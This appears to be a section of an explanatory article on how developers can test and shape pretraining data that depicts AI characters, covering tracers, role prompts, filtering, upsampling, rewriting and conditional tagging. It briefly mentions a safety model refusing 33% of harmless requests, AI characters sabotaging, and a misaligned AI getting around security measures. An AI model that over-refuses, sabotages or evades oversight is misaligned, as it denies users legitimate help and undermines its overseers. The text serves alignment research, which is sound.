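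Some evidence suggests that a tracer can survive post-training. Minder and colleagues inserted comments into pretraining documents. These comments cited numbered articles of a constitution, and the researchers later removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. On average, the finished model still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did with the full post-training data, whereas a model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the training text. But they were written in the Assistant's own voice, so a story character's habit may not last as well.

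Tracers can't replace the misbehaviour tests. A model might copy a character's harmless remark about otters but not its sabotage, because post-training discourages only the sabotage.

### Casting the model in different roles

If the stories about misaligned robots make a model behave worse, it may have come to see itself as more like those robots, or it may have learned that AIs tend to behave badly. To separate these explanations, the developer can ask the same test questions after each of the prompts "You are an AI assistant", "You are a robot" and "You are a superintelligence", and again with no role.

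The table gives three invented results. Each figure is the rise in misbehaviour, in percentage points, when the robots in the training stories are misaligned instead of aligned.

| No role | Assistant | Robot | Superintelligence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | The model learned about robots but doesn't treat itself as one |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | The model expects AIs in general to behave badly |
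| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | The model's default self-concept has moved towards a robot |

Another possible explanation for the second result is that the model behaves worse whoever it is supposed to be. The developer could check this by adding a human role, such as an accountant. The developer could also ask the model to predict what a typical robot would do. If its predictions change but its own choices don't, it has probably learned something about robots without applying it to itself.

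Small changes in wording can matter as much as the role. When Tice and colleagues gave their ordinary post-trained model no system prompt beyond instructions for answering, it chose the misaligned option 35% of the time. The rate was 41% with "You are an AI assistant" and 34% when the prompt added that the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. Each role therefore needs to be tested with several wordings. A model told that it is a robot may also play a villain to fit what the user seems to want, so a fair test compares differently trained models given the same prompt.

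### Removing documents or adding more

The gap between the aligned and misaligned sets isn't enough to decide what to do with a tagged corpus. The developer also needs a model trained on neutral text of the same length, with no AI characters. All three of these invented results have the same 10-point gap:

| Misaligned stories | Neutral text | Aligned stories | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
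| 30% | 20% | 20% | Removing misaligned documents |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | Adding aligned documents |
| 30% | 35% | 20% | Adding aligned documents and keeping the misaligned ones |

The last row may look unlikely, but it resembles what OpenAI found in its chat tests, where both kinds of document seemed to help.

Removal makes sense only for types whose misaligned documents do worse than neutral text. It may have gone wrong if the model has learned too little about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues' filtered base model scored higher than the ordinary one on tests of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. The researchers think it understood AI systems poorly and was answering closer to random. If removal changes nothing, the search may have missed too many documents. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples, and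 the android classifier in the earlier example caught 80%.

Some documents may be worth removing whatever type of AI they depict, and a type tag doesn't help find them. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in the same article for filtering out discussions of security measures. A misaligned AI would then have to work out for itself how to get around those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

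Upsampling a type is justified if its aligned documents do better than both neutral text and the same amount of aligned text about other types. The most likely failure is that the model only learns to answer the test questions. Its scores would then improve on questions that resemble the added documents and hardly anywhere else, as happened in OpenAI's experiment. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents also made little difference to their base models' scores on a test of five broad personality traits, so they suspected the effect was fairly narrow.

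To catch this, the developer should use tests that are progressively less like the documents, starting with multiple-choice questions on new topics, then open conversation, then tasks with real tools. Some questions should have a right answer that looks wrong, such as withholding a patient's address from a caller posing as a supervisor. A model that has learned to pick the most open-sounding option will fail these. If stories about honest human clerks improve the scores as much as stories about honest assistants do, the model has probably learned which answers are good without learning much about itself.

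Upsampling can also make a model less capable. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and scores on some of the tests fell further.

### Rewriting the character

Whether rewriting a document helps depends directly on the interaction. If misaligned assistants do more harm than misaligned robots, turning the assistant in a bad story into a robot would reduce the harm and keep most of the story. In the invented results above, this change would remove 6 of the 10 points. Likewise, turning a kind robot into an assistant should strengthen a good example.

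Developers can already rewrite text on the necessary scale. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web text into more than 100 billion tokens of safer material. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. In a separate set of dialogues about refusing harmful requests, they replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. This is close to changing a character's type, but they did it for variety and didn't report what difference it made.

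A model trained on rewritten text may end up with false beliefs. Developers shouldn't turn the chatbot in a news report into a robot, because that would make the report false. Even when they rewrite fiction, they should check that the model can still describe well-known films correctly.

A model can also become too cautious. Maini and colleagues combined rewriting with filtering, refusals and warning tags, and the success rate of attacks on their model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Minder and colleagues found that this model refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for their own small models. When they applied their own post-training to its base model instead, the rate was 17%, so rewriting was probably not the main cause.

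Changing the type may also be less effective than changing who is speaking. In a small-scale test by Minder and colleagues, first-person comments helped make a model follow the constitution, but third-person comments did little. If the same is true of stories, a story told by an assistant could influence the model more than a story about one.

### Letting the model read the tag

The remaining option, conditional pretraining, is to leave the document as it is and put the tag in front of it, where the model can read it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the basic idea to CTRL, a 2019 model trained on documents that began with codes for features such as their source. A user could steer the model by starting a prompt with one of these codes.

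Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tagging to reduce unwanted text. They scored each sentence for toxicity, put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, and trained a model on all the sentences. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" tag. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. The model had only 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

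A short formula shows why a marker might help. A model without one has to infer what kind of document it is continuing:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, kind) × P(kind | text)

The sum is over all the kinds of document the text could belong to. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that whoever writes the text controls the last term. If a prompt reads like the start of a *Terminator* film, the document is more likely to be a story about a murderous AI, and this changes the model's continuation. If a tag states the kind of document, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

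For AI characters, the tag could be "robot, misaligned" or "assistant, aligned", and the developer would put "assistant, aligned" before every conversation in post-training and in use. This approach is most attractive when misaligned documents contain something worth learning, as in the last row of the table comparing misaligned, neutral and aligned text. Transformer also reports that a model could learn to recognise bad stories that nobody had labelled, so the tagger wouldn't need to find nearly all of them. Type belongs in the tag only if the experiment shows an interaction. Otherwise the behaviour label should be enough.

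A tag that records only the type of AI could backfire. If many documents marked "assistant" show assistants behaving badly, putting that marker before a conversation might make the model behave badly too. Inaccurate tags are also a problem, because a model trained on them would learn to give them little weight. In the earlier example, only 55% of the documents flagged for androids contained one.

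The clearest sign of failure is good behaviour that depends on the tag. The developer should test the model with the right tag, with no tag, and with "misaligned" typed into the user's message. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a partial safeguard, which is to leave a random 10% of documents untagged so that the model also learns to work without tags. This keeps the model usable but doesn't guarantee that it will behave well.

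Later work uses far more than two markers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes starting each training example with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers stopped training the model to predict that line but kept showing it to the model. A line like this could also include the type of AI a document depicts.

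Castillo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to any hand-picked set of tags, which is that a developer who later finds that another attribute matters has to restart pretraining. They replaced the markers with 844 features that another model had already learned to recognise in text, and fed them in through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Someone can then steer the finished model with a one-sentence description of the behaviour they want. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts better than comparable open models. They haven't used the method to study depictions of AI, but it would suit a developer who doesn't yet know whether a character's influence depends on its type, its manner or some incidental detail.
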